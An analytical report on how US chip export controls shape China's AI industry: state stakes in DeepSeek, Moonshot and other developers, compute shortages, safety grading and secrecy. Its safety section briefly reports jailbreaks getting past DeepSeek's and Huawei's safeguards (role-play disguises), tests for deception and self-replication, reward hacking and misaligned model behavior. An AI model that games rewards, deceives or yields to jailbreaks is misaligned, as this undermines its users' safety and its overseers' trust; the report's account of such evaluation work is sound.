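China has also shut out foreign suppliers without any American embargo. Brookings gives the example of payment cards, where Chinese authorities kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments while UnionPay, the Chinese network, caught up, although merchants got worse service. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard didn't process its first domestic payment until 2024. From 2015 to 2019, China's industry ministry kept a list of approved makers of electric car batteries, all of them Chinese,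 and carmakers that bought from others risked losing subsidies.

The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are even harder to attribute to American policy. A company can import only as many H200s as both governments allow, so the stricter limit sets the total. The United States had licensed more than 879,000 AI chips for China by May 2026, while Beijing's likely limit was below 200,000, according to the July account. A higher American limit would not have let in any more H200s. If Beijing had only been sharing out what foreigners would sell, it would not have left 600,000 chips in storage while Chinese companies paid triple on the unofficial market.

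American rules may still have caused Beijing's refusal. Brookings argues that Chinese officials no longer trust American suppliers, because Washington allowed the H20, blocked it and then allowed it again within months. If developers built their work around the H200, the United States could cut them off in the same way. The timing fits this explanation. Eight years after setting up its chip fund, China's government still let private companies buy Nvidia's best chips without asking permission. It tightened its restrictions on the H20 only after the United States had blocked the chip.

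Orders for six million graphics cards suggest that Chinese AI companies need American chips, although Brookings also argues that they don't, because they can design models to suit Chinese ones. More likely, the companies want foreign chips and the government is willing to accept weaker models for a few years in exchange for a stronger chip industry.

Huawei's rise could also explain the timing. Before 2022 China had no AI chipmaker that could replace Nvidia, and by 2025 it had Huawei. The payment and battery cases suggest that officials close a market once they have a domestic supplier worth protecting. But the chip controls gave Huawei many of its customers, so its rise isn't a cause separate from the controls.

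The orders to state-funded data centers extend the earlier rules for government offices and state companies, and similar orders would probably have come without the controls. Restrictions on what private developers may buy are a bigger break with earlier policy. The battery list shows that such restrictions were possible, but in AI they began after the controls, and distrust of American supply gives officials an obvious motive for them. The controls therefore probably brought these restrictions forward by years, although no comparison can measure how many.

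The American rule on remote access should further strengthen the Chinese government's control over compute, because the rule limits a source that needed no import permit. According to Kok and colleagues, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that the compute Chinese firms could use abroad would grow from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

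Lifting the controls might not undo this. When the US government moved to allow exports of the H200 to China, the Chinese government kept its own restrictions. Zimbabwe similarly kept rationing foreign currency after sanctions ended.

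## Company records of China's model developers

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, StepFun, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) are China's leading independent developers of AI models. If the chip controls bring AI development under state control, government bodies should be gaining shares or votes in these five companies. If the controls reduce the number of developers, the weaker ones should be closing, selling themselves or giving up on large models. So far the state has gained a financial interest but very few votes. The five companies are short of chips but are still developing large models.

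### Government money behind private funds

WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traces the owners of all five companies as of August 6, 2026. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, and its Chinese operating company has thirteen direct shareholders, including its founder, Yang Zhilin (51.8%), a Tencent vehicle and several investment funds. None of the thirteen is a government body, so Moonshot appears entirely private at the level of direct ownership.

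But an investment fund has investors of its own. WireScreen followed each shareholder back to its final owners and calculated their "look-through" stakes by multiplying the percentages along the way:

Look-through stake = share of the fund × the fund's share of the company

One growth fund owns 11.8% of Moonshot's operating company. Suppose a city government supplied 40% (an invented figure) of that fund's money. The city's look-through stake would be 40% × 11.8% ≈ 4.7%, although the city would not appear on Moonshot's share register. If an owner has money in several funds that hold shares in a company, its total look-through stake is the sum of its stakes through each fund.

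Counted this way, 18 government bodies own 18.1% of the operating company. The largest holder, with 7.4%, is the National Council for Social Security Fund, which manages a national pension reserve. Shenzhen's finance bureau has 2.7%, and the thirteen smallest holders average less than 0.4% each. WireScreen separately lists state enterprises (4.5%), government guidance funds (3.6%) and state-linked insurers (1.8%). Adding these to the 18.1% gives 28%, but that total could count some of the money twice.

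A look-through stake measures a claim on profits rather than voting power. In an investment partnership, the general partner usually makes the decisions, however little it has invested. A pension fund that supplied most of a partnership's money might therefore have no say over Moonshot, while a state-owned general partner that invested hardly anything could vote the whole 11.8%. The 18 bodies also belong to different cities and levels of government, so they may not act together. Yang alone holds more than half of the shares. Public money helps finance Moonshot, but these records don't suggest that officials run it.

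Chinese filings also omit investors in overseas holding companies. Moonshot, like most of the five, was set up with one. Press reports have put Alibaba's stake in Moonshot anywhere from the mid-teens to 36%, but neither figure is confirmed. If foreign and private investors hold much of the parent company, the state's share of the whole group could be well below 18.1%.

### Founders' votes and competitors' money

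The state has a smaller known stake in the other developers than in Moonshot, although the figures aren't fully comparable:

| Company | Founders or leaders | State bodies | Investors with AI models of their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 81.6% | 0.28%, with votes | Tencent |
| Moonshot | 51.8% | 18.1%, through funds | Tencent, Alibaba |
| StepFun | No current figure | Shanghai state investors, size unknown | Tencent |
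| MiniMax | 22.7% of shares, but most votes | No figure | Alibaba (12.6%), Tencent |
| Zhipu | 30.2%, held by eight allied shareholders | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | Tencent |

MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, keeps control because his shares carry extra votes. For example, a founder with 20% of a company's shares has 71% of the votes if those shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one. When MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, Yan had 72.1% of the votes.

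StepFun's ownership is the hardest to judge. Shanghai state investors and the insurer China Life joined its January 2026 funding round, and it converted into a joint-stock company in April, so WireScreen has no up-to-date ownership percentages. StepFun also gave up its foreign holding structure in April, as Chinese regulators have been pressing companies to do. This change brings more of a company's ownership under Chinese law whether or not the state buys shares.

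Large competitors have invested in more of these companies than the state has. Tencent has invested in all five and Alibaba in three, though both develop models themselves. Developers that share an investor may compete less than unrelated ones, so the number of companies may overstate how dispersed the industry is. But chip controls needn't be the reason for these investments, since Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, in the United States, where chip controls haven't caused a shortage.

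### DeepSeek's new investors

DeepSeek ran for three years on the wealth of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. According to *China’s AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days* (Dina, 2026), Liang decided to seek outside money after Anthropic previewed its Mythos model in April 2026, because he concluded that matching it would take far more data and compute.

DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan that June. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself, although some people had expected a state fund for the chip industry to lead the round, as Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Tencent contributed about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. They and the other commercial investors had to put their money into an entity that Liang controls, give up their votes and keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek went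 public sooner. Only a national AI investment fund, which paid about 1 billion yuan for a 0.28% stake, received shares with votes.

In the next round, state-backed institutions supplied about 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan that DeepSeek raised by October, up from 2% of the June round, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). They included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. China Mobile and the brokerage Citic Securities each put in about 8 billion yuan, and China Telecom and China Life also took part.

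The terms for commercial investors stayed the same. As 郑 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, they again put their money into a partnership and received no votes. The partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, has 31 outside investors, and its general partner is a company 99% owned by Liang. That company's share of the partnership's capital fell from 83.33% to 0.0001%, but it remains the general partner, so Liang still controls the partnership's 17.3% stake in DeepSeek.

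DeepSeek's filing of November 17 makes it possible to estimate how much the state gained. 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) gives the company's registered capital as 16.45 million yuan before the round and 19.92 million after it, so new shares make up 17.4% of the total. If state investors paid for 27% of those shares, they received

0.27 × 17.4% = 4.7%

of DeepSeek. Adding the AI fund's earlier stake brings the state's financial interest to about 4.9%. The AI fund is still the only outside investor that holds its shares directly, and its stake rose from 0.28% to just 0.39%. The state's claim on DeepSeek's profits therefore grew about seventeen times over, while its share of the votes barely changed.

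Liang's own stake fell to about 67.4%, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). This is consistent with him keeping all his shares while DeepSeek issued new ones, since 82.6% of his earlier 81.6% is 67.4%.

Investors had little power to change the terms. In *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, 杨 (2026) reports that one state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from joining such a partnership. DeepSeek turned down at least one other would-be investor, and those who asked for better terms were told there was no room to negotiate. A company that officials were trying to take over could hardly treat state investors this way.

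The AI fund's 0.39% stake in DeepSeek could still give it more influence than the stake's size suggests. In 2021 a state-owned company took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. There is no public sign that the AI fund has a right to a board seat at DeepSeek. The ByteDance deal came before the chip controls, so a chip shortage didn't give Chinese officials the idea of using small stakes for influence.

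#### Did the chip shortage bring in the state?

DeepSeek first planned to raise about 50 billion yuan in the second round, then doubled the amount. People familiar with the deal told The Information that DeepSeek did so because high-end Nvidia chips kept getting more expensive and it worried about an AI bubble. If so, the chip shortage may have indirectly increased the state's stake by making DeepSeek need more money than private investors would provide.

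The amounts don't fit this explanation well. Investors other than the state supplied about 77 billion of the 105.5 billion yuan (73%), so DeepSeek could have met its original target without state money. It might have raised the full amount privately, since Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) attributes the higher target to overwhelming investor demand. DeepSeek may have wanted China Mobile and China Telecom as investors for other reasons, such as their data centers and business customers.

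A stock market listing could give Chinese regulators another source of leverage over DeepSeek without their buying a stake, because the company will need their approval to list. Citic Securities, one of the new investors, is also preparing the listing in Shanghai, which DeepSeek hopes to complete in 2027, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*.

### State finance before the chip controls

State money already dominated Chinese private equity before the chip controls of October 2022. State-affiliated investors supplied just under 79% of the capital committed to the market in 2021 and more than 90% in 2025, according to data from the provider Zerone cited in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). The controls could have contributed only to the later increase of 11 or 12 percentage points.

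Even that increase has other likely causes. Chen writes that Western venture capitalists and wealthy Chinese families have pulled back. The US government restricted American investment in Chinese AI under rules separate from the chip controls, and Beijing's crackdown on technology companies from late 2020 had already scared many investors. President Xi Jinping has also urged financial firms to invest early in "hard technology", which he might well have done even without a chip shortage.

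The leading AI developers rely on the state less than the rest of the market does. State investors supplied about 19% of the money DeepSeek raised in its two rounds, far below Zerone's figure of 90% for the market. The comparison is rough, because Zerone tracks capital committed to the private equity market and much of DeepSeek's money came directly from companies such as Tencent. But it suggests that officials didn't need a special plan to take stakes in these companies, since state investors are almost everywhere a Chinese startup might go to raise tens of billions of yuan.

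None of the five developers began as a state-owned company. The state became involved later, mostly as a financial investor, and the founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax kept control. The government gets more direct leverage from its power to approve chip purchases, which it can use on a company whatever its shareholders think.

### Short of chips and revenue

Smaller developers could fail or merge even if the state never takes control of them. Moonshot has given the clearest public evidence of a chip shortage. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that within days the company stopped accepting new subscribers because demand was close to the limit of its computing capacity. Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the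 leading American models.

A successful launch can also overwhelm a company that has plenty of chips. OpenAI limited image generation in March 2025 because too many people were using it. But OpenAI could buy or rent more of the best chips if it had the money. Moonshot reportedly relies on Alibaba for about 20,000 Nvidia chips, so it may need a competitor's help to grow.

The American rule on remote access has added to the pressure. In November 2026 The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips abroad. Zhipu has reportedly faced delays as well. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) warns that the restrictions could slow Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot just as they were catching up with American companies.

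Benjamin Ho, the Maybank analyst, expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to compete best for chips inside China because they invested early in data centers and hardware there. He considers Moonshot and MiniMax the most vulnerable because they would have to rent chips from their rivals. Ho made this forecast within days of the rule taking effect, but it follows from who owns the chips.

The rule hurts the platform companies too. Kok and colleagues report that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects the rule to delay a future version of the company's Hunyuan model. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centers. Bankers also stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center that was to serve ByteDance. These companies may well lose more compute in absolute terms than the independent developers, but they would still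 have more left.

Tencent and Alibaba also have much more money than China's independent model developers. 未尽研究's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot together earned only slightly more than $2 billion a year from AI in mid-2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned over $100 billion. Tencent and Alibaba spent about 120 billion yuan ($18 billion) on AI infrastructure and equipment in a single quarter, about nine times the three independent developers' combined annual earnings.

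We can't attribute this whole gap to the chip controls, because the same article also cites lower spending by Chinese customers, weaker models and the difficulty of charging for models that anyone can download. Still, the shortages of chips and revenue make each other worse. Moonshot turned away customers who were ready to pay, and lower revenue makes it harder to buy or rent the chips it needs to serve them.

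### Record funding and a data center in Inner Mongolia

Investors don't seem to expect the independent developers to disappear. DeepSeek raised about 156.5 billion yuan, or $23 billion, in two rounds within a few months. Moonshot raised about $7.5 billion in 2026. MiniMax had raised another HK$16 billion by July, half a year after its listing, and Zhipu plans to raise 15 billion yuan through a second listing in mainland China. Dina reports that, across all industries, China had 381 private startups worth at least $1 billion in June 2026, 38 more than a year earlier.

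Dina argues that American pressure is contributing to this boom. That may be true for companies that make substitutes for foreign chips, but the boom could have happened anyway, because investors were also investing heavily in AI in countries that faced no controls. Funding can also concentrate an industry. DeepSeek raised about three times as much as Moonshot, and a developer outside the leading group might struggle to raise a tenth of Moonshot's total.

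The leading independent companies still make competitive models. At its release, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on some tests, including a ranking of code for web pages. Its developer, a startup, trained a model close to the best in the world even though it was running out of chips to serve subscribers. American companies have since released stronger models.

DeepSeek plans to add one gigawatt of computing capacity at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia to end its dependence on other companies' data centers, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026). It would build part of the capacity and rent the rest, and some should be running by late 2027 or early 2028. No Chinese company currently operates a site of that size, though American companies are planning sites of three and five gigawatts. Zhipu is working on its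 own one-gigawatt project, which would use only Chinese chips.

The first chips at Ulanqab may all come from Huawei. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. The order would probably fill only part of the site, because one gigawatt would give each chip more than six kilowatts, several times what an AI chip normally needs, including its cooling and networking.

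An order of 160,000 chips would be more than a tenth of the 1.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. An order of this size shows that an independent developer can compete with the platform companies for Chinese chips, at least if it has DeepSeek's money. It would also leave fewer chips for other buyers. DeepSeek would become less dependent on rival cloud companies but more dependent on Huawei, which is also a competitor.

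### Companies that entered and companies that gave up

DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun all started in 2023, after the first chip controls. The controls therefore didn't stop new companies from entering the industry or becoming leaders in it. But they may have deterred other founders who couldn't get enough chips.

The five companies are also a misleading sample, since WireScreen chose them for having pulled ahead of the rest. Chinese reporters used to include two others, 01.AI and Baichuan, among the country's leading AI startups. In early 2025, 01.AI stopped training very large models, and Baichuan turned mainly to medical AI. Fewer independent developers are now trying to build the best general models, but a count of companies would not show this because both still exist.

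A chip shortage may have contributed to 01.AI and Baichuan pulling back, but similar things happened to startups in the United States. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the model developer Inflection, Amazon hired the founders of Adept, and Google hired those of Character.AI. All three startups had been free to buy Nvidia's best chips. Rising costs and competition from richer companies can therefore explain why the two Chinese companies pulled back, although a shortage would have made their position worse.

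Until late 2026, the controls seem to have made smaller developers more dependent on larger ones without clearly reducing their number. The remote-access rule could change this in 2027, especially for Moonshot and MiniMax, which rent much of their compute and have no data center project comparable to DeepSeek's.

### What statistics can tell us about so few companies

Liu, Liu, Makarin and Wen found that foreign export controls led Chinese firms to innovate more. This finding doesn't show whether any industry became more concentrated, because the number of firms can fall while those that remain innovate more.

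Economists don't yet seem to have measured how the chip controls affected subsidies to Chinese AI developers or the entry of new ones. The controls apply to every developer in China, so there is no unaffected group for a difference-in-differences comparison. Researchers could instead compare developers that train large models with those that only adapt them, as suggested for Russia.

China may have too few developers for even that comparison to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers had 30 companies of each kind, and that 20% of those training large models gave up within two years, compared with 10% of the others. The standard error of the difference would be

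√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 30 + 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percentage points. Chance alone could easily produce a 10-point difference, so even a doubling of the failure rate would be hard to detect.

Zhipu's record provides very limited evidence that blacklisting doesn't ruin independent developers or push them into state ownership. The United States added Zhipu to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, in January 2025, when the other four developers were not on American restriction lists. Zhipu still became the first of the five to list its shares, and in June 2026 it was worth $95 billion, more than DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. Government bodies and Tsinghua University together own 8.4% of Zhipu, less than half of the state's look-through stake in Moonshot's operating company. But Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua and had public backing before the blacklisting, and one company can't establish a pattern.

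### Building on other companies' models

Small companies can take part in AI development without training a large model, because Chinese developers publish many of theirs as open-weight models. A Chinese startup could build on these models, as two American companies have. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, began building on Kimi K3 within weeks of its release, 未尽研究 reports. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, adapted an earlier Kimi model for its own use.

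Running K3 still takes a lot of hardware. If each of its 2.8 trillion parameters takes half a byte, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory. A server with eight H200 chips has about 1.13 terabytes, so a company would need at least two. At the unofficial Chinese price of more than 6 million yuan per server, two would cost over 12 million yuan, or about $1.8 million. That is far less than the cost of training K3, but a lot for a small business. Most small businesses would choose a smaller model or pay a cloud company to run K3 for them, and many of the Chinese companies that could run it are again the platform companies.

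Open-weight models therefore spread the ability to make AI products much more widely than the ability to train frontier models. Dozens of startups can share what one developer has learned, but only as long as that developer keeps publishing its models. Moonshot released K3 under its own license, which it designed to earn more from other companies' use of the model. If a shortage of chips and revenue leads developers to tighten their licenses or stop publishing, small companies could lose access to the best models even if all five independent developers survive.

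## Evidence on safety practice and secrecy

Chip controls could change how carefully Chinese developers test their models, and how much outsiders learn about them, by reducing the number of developers or tying them more closely to the state. Nobody seems to have measured either effect. The nearest evidence compares different kinds of Chinese developers and covers only about half a dozen. There is more evidence on secrecy, but some of that secrecy predates the controls.

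### Scrutiny, racing and the number of developers

When several companies compete, outsiders can compare their models, and an engineer who quits over a safety dispute can find another employer. A single developer that relies on officials for chips has less to fear from critics, and officials may treat criticism of it as criticism of national policy. If officials order it to catch up with the United States, it may skip tests that would delay a model. Secrecy rules can also stop its staff from warning outsiders.

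A shortage of compute could harm safety no matter who owns the developers, because safety tests use compute too. A company that has to turn away paying customers, as Moonshot did in July 2026, has a reason to run fewer tests.

The opposite argument is that fewer developers means less of a race. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build a powerful AI first. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and safety slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. In the harshest case, where losing is as bad as a disaster, the runner-up drops all precautions. The leader can then afford only as much safety as it has lead:

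s = x₁ − x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the capabilities of the leader and the runner-up. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average lead among n teams is 1 ÷ (n + 1). Going from five teams to two raises the leader's average safety level from about 0.17 to 0.33, which lowers the chance of disaster from 83% to 67%. This example illustrates why fewer teams could mean more caution, but the numbers aren't forecasts.

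The benefit is smaller if American developers are in the same race. With five Chinese and five American teams, the average lead would be 1/11, or 0.09. Merging the Chinese teams into one would raise it to 1/7, or 0.14. That gain could disappear if the merged team pooled everyone's chips and came much closer to the American leader.

Teams in the model also take greater risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, so hiding progress could make a race safer. Hiding safety tests doesn't have this benefit, because it mainly stops outsiders from finding mistakes.

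State-backed laboratories may also have more room for safety research, since they don't have to sell a product and the government can tell them to do this research.

### Grades for Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek

The most detailed comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using public evidence up to June 3, 2026 and a company survey. The overall score averages the domain grades, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Anthropic came first, and the index covers three Chinese companies:

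| Domain | Z.ai (Zhipu) | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |
| Overall score | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 2.66 |

None of the three developers had a safety framework, which is a published plan that sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Z.ai and Alibaba got slightly better grades in that domain partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

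The kind of company doesn't explain the scores. Alibaba, a platform company, practically tied with Z.ai, an independent developer, while the two independent developers were 0.41 points apart. Chip shortages don't explain the scores either. Elon Musk's xAI and France's Mistral could buy all the Nvidia chips they could afford, but they scored 0.65 and 0.33, below the three Chinese companies' average of 0.74.

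Poor disclosure can also look like poor safety practice. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell the two apart, and Z.ai was the only one of the three Chinese companies to answer its survey. Alibaba and DeepSeek may run tests they never publish.

The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' grades reflected Chinese regulation more than the companies' own efforts. They also criticized all three for "complete passivity" in leaving long-term safety to the government. On this account, the state raises the minimum standard but gives companies an excuse not to exceed it. This worry differs from the one about secretive state projects, and it applies to companies in which the state holds hardly any votes.

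Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organization, reports in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* that several private developers have done more on safety since the index's cutoff date. It reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model in September 2026, and in October it covered a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on cyber offense in Moonshot's Kimi. It also described how DeepSeek tries to prevent reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task properly. None of these steps required state ownership, though some may have been responses to regulatory pressure.

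### State-backed laboratories and Huawei

The index does not grade Huawei or any state-backed laboratory, the organizations that matter most to the argument about state control.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has gone further in its written safety policy than any of the three graded companies. In July 2025, it published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, which sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" as early warnings. In a companion report, the laboratory tested recent models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory couldn't rule out that most had also crossed the yellow lines for biological and chemical risks.

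This supports the idea that state-backed laboratories have more freedom to work on safety. But the laboratory gives up little by being strict, since it doesn't depend on a mass-market chatbot and China's strongest models come from private companies. Concordia AI also helped write the framework, so it is not a fully independent judge of it.

The Beijing Academy of AI, founded in 2018 with support from the city and the science ministry, develops tools for evaluating models. In 2024 it hosted a meeting at which Chinese and Western scientists agreed on red lines for AI. The United States put it on the Entity List in March 2025, so American organizations now need a license to send it controlled technology. An American restriction thus made it harder to cooperate with a state-backed laboratory that was already in contact with foreign safety researchers.

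Counts of research papers are weak evidence about any of these types. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of advanced AI and named 11 key research groups that had written many of them. Some of the best-known groups work at universities, which are publicly funded but don't build the leading models, and companies may not use even the excellent methods that universities publish.

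Huawei is the most important gap, because officials reportedly favor it in chip production and it also builds its own models. One project suggests what Huawei means by safety. In September 2025 Reuters reported that Huawei and Zhejiang University had used 1,000 of Huawei's chips to retrain DeepSeek's R1 model. According to Huawei, the new version blocked politically sensitive topics nearly 100% of the time in ordinary use, but 40% of the time when users disguised their requests, for example as role play.

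China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political goals tightly constrain what Chinese companies and scientists can do, and that parts of the official idea of safety would count as unsafe in freer societies. It also quotes a more hopeful researcher, Scott Singer, who saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in China and the United States. Both views could be right, because a model can refuse both to discuss protests and to help build a weapon. But a state project that spent most of its safety budget on censorship would do little about the risks that worry foreign governments.

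Huawei staff have taken some risk in criticizing the company publicly. In July 2025 an anonymous author who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu models accused colleagues of copying other companies' work, which Huawei denied. Although the dispute was about copying, it suggests that an insider might have to raise a safety warning anonymously. Silence isn't unique to China, though, as only two of the nine companies in the index, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy.

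The whole comparison rests on six organizations:

| Developer | Kind | Full safety framework | Index score | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Published in 2025 | Not graded | Tested models in seven risk areas |
| Beijing Academy of AI | State-backed laboratory | None known | Not graded | Builds evaluation tools |
| Alibaba Cloud | Platform company | None by June 2026 | 0.87 | Disclosed misaligned behavior in its models |
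| Z.ai | Independent developer | None by June 2026 | 0.88 | Released GLM-5.3 in stages |
| DeepSeek | Independent developer | None by June 2026 | 0.47 | Published tests of R1 after its release |
| Huawei | Chipmaker and model developer | None known | Not graded | Retrained R1 to block political topics |

One of the two state-backed laboratories has a full framework, and none of the four companies does. If only one of the six developers had a framework and it were chosen at random, it would be a state-backed laboratory one time in three. The sample is therefore too small to show whether state backing makes a developer safer or less safe.

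### Government tests of Chinese models

Every company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must test it first, whoever owns the company. A 2024 technical standard requires the developer to have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in a second set, which it should not answer, and may refuse no more than 5% of those in a third, harmless set. Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, privacy and business misconduct. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally, where a dangerous new ability might first appear.

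Official interest in other dangers started low but is growing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank, which accepted that people might lose control of very advanced AI but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Concordia AI reported that by September 2026 China's AI regulator was also warning about loss of control and about AI in biology.

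Some government testing depends on companies signing up. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, invited Chinese companies to register for safety tests. If registration is voluntary, the developers with the weakest safeguards have the most reason not to register.

In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, using a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. The department writes the chip controls too, so it has an interest in showing Chinese AI as dangerous. But DeepSeek publishes its models, so anyone can repeat the test.

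DeepSeek gave a more favorable account of R1's safety in *Nature* that same month. It rated the model about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-4o without extra filters, and safer with them. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can refuse plain harmful requests and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. But DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025, about eight months before the journal published these tests.

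### Supercomputers that owners stopped announcing

Chinese owners once advertised their fastest computers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study partly by Epoch AI staff, reports that such announcements in the late 2010s and early 2020s frequently led to American sanctions. The United States blacklisted the computer maker Sugon, the chip designer Phytium and several national supercomputing centers because it feared military use. In 2022 China stopped submitting machines to the Top500 list. Pilz and colleagues think the sanctions are the likely reason China began to release less information.

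The chip controls can't have started this change, because they began only in October 2022, and the number of Chinese AI supercomputers that the researchers could find fell in both 2021 and 2022. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the controls may have given owners another reason to stay silent, especially those with smuggled chips.

Their data don't show an overall decline in disclosure. From the end of 2020 to the end of 2024, their dataset consistently covered between 10% and 20% of China's AI computing power, about the same as for the United States, and the number of new Chinese systems rose again in 2024. But the national total comes from the market researcher IDC, which may also miss hidden chips, so a decline could go undetected. For example, if the dataset contains 15 units of computing power and IDC counts 100, measured coverage is 15%. If owners then hide another 30 units from both,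 true coverage falls below 12%, but measured coverage stays at 15%.

The types of chips in the dataset suggest that smuggling is only part of the explanation. The dataset contains between 20% and 37% of the H100s and H200s that Nvidia had made, but under 1.5% of the A800s and H800s, which Nvidia designed for China, and no H20s. Chinese companies bought most of those China-specific chips legally, so they had no smuggling to hide. They may have feared that announcing a large cluster would lead to further restrictions. They may also have kept quiet for ordinary business reasons, since the dataset includes less than 4% of Google's own AI chips, and Google faces no sanctions.

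Ending the controls would affect secrecy differently depending on its cause. A company that hides smuggled chips would have little reason to keep doing so if it could buy chips openly. A company that fears the blacklist would become less secretive only if the United States also stopped blacklisting Chinese AI companies. Secrecy that Chinese officials order for their own reasons could last much longer.

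### Limits on travel and on leaving China

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway had to report their plans and, on returning, describe what they had done and whom they had met. Two weeks later The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that DeepSeek's parent company was holding passports.

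According to the Journal, officials worried that travelers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might have an executive detained as a bargaining chip, as Canada had detained Huawei's chief financial officer at American request in 2018. The worry about detention is a reaction to American policy, though not to the chip controls in particular, and the worry about leaks could exist without any American restrictions. The reports about DeepSeek also came soon after R1 made the company famous, so its success is a more obvious trigger than its shortage of chips.

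Newer rules cover moving people and companies abroad. State Council Order 837, in force since July 1, 2026, extends controls on outbound investment to individual residents and treats cross-border personnel services as technology exports, according to *After Order 837 Takes Effect* (2026). A Chinese AI engineer who works for a foreign developer could therefore fall under technology export rules.

The Manus case shows that Chinese officials are willing to block a private AI company's sale to a foreign buyer. Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that December Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Several ministries began investigating within two weeks, according to the Chinese magazine 南风窗 (2026). The government blocked the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again.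 A company in Singapore can get American chips and investors more easily than one in Beijing, so American restrictions may have encouraged the kind of departure that Chinese officials then stopped.

These limits have not cut off contact between safety researchers. At a July 2026 forum in Shanghai, the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory, discussed AI systems that improve themselves, according to Concordia AI. But if foreigners have to come to China, Chinese officials have more say over who meets whom.

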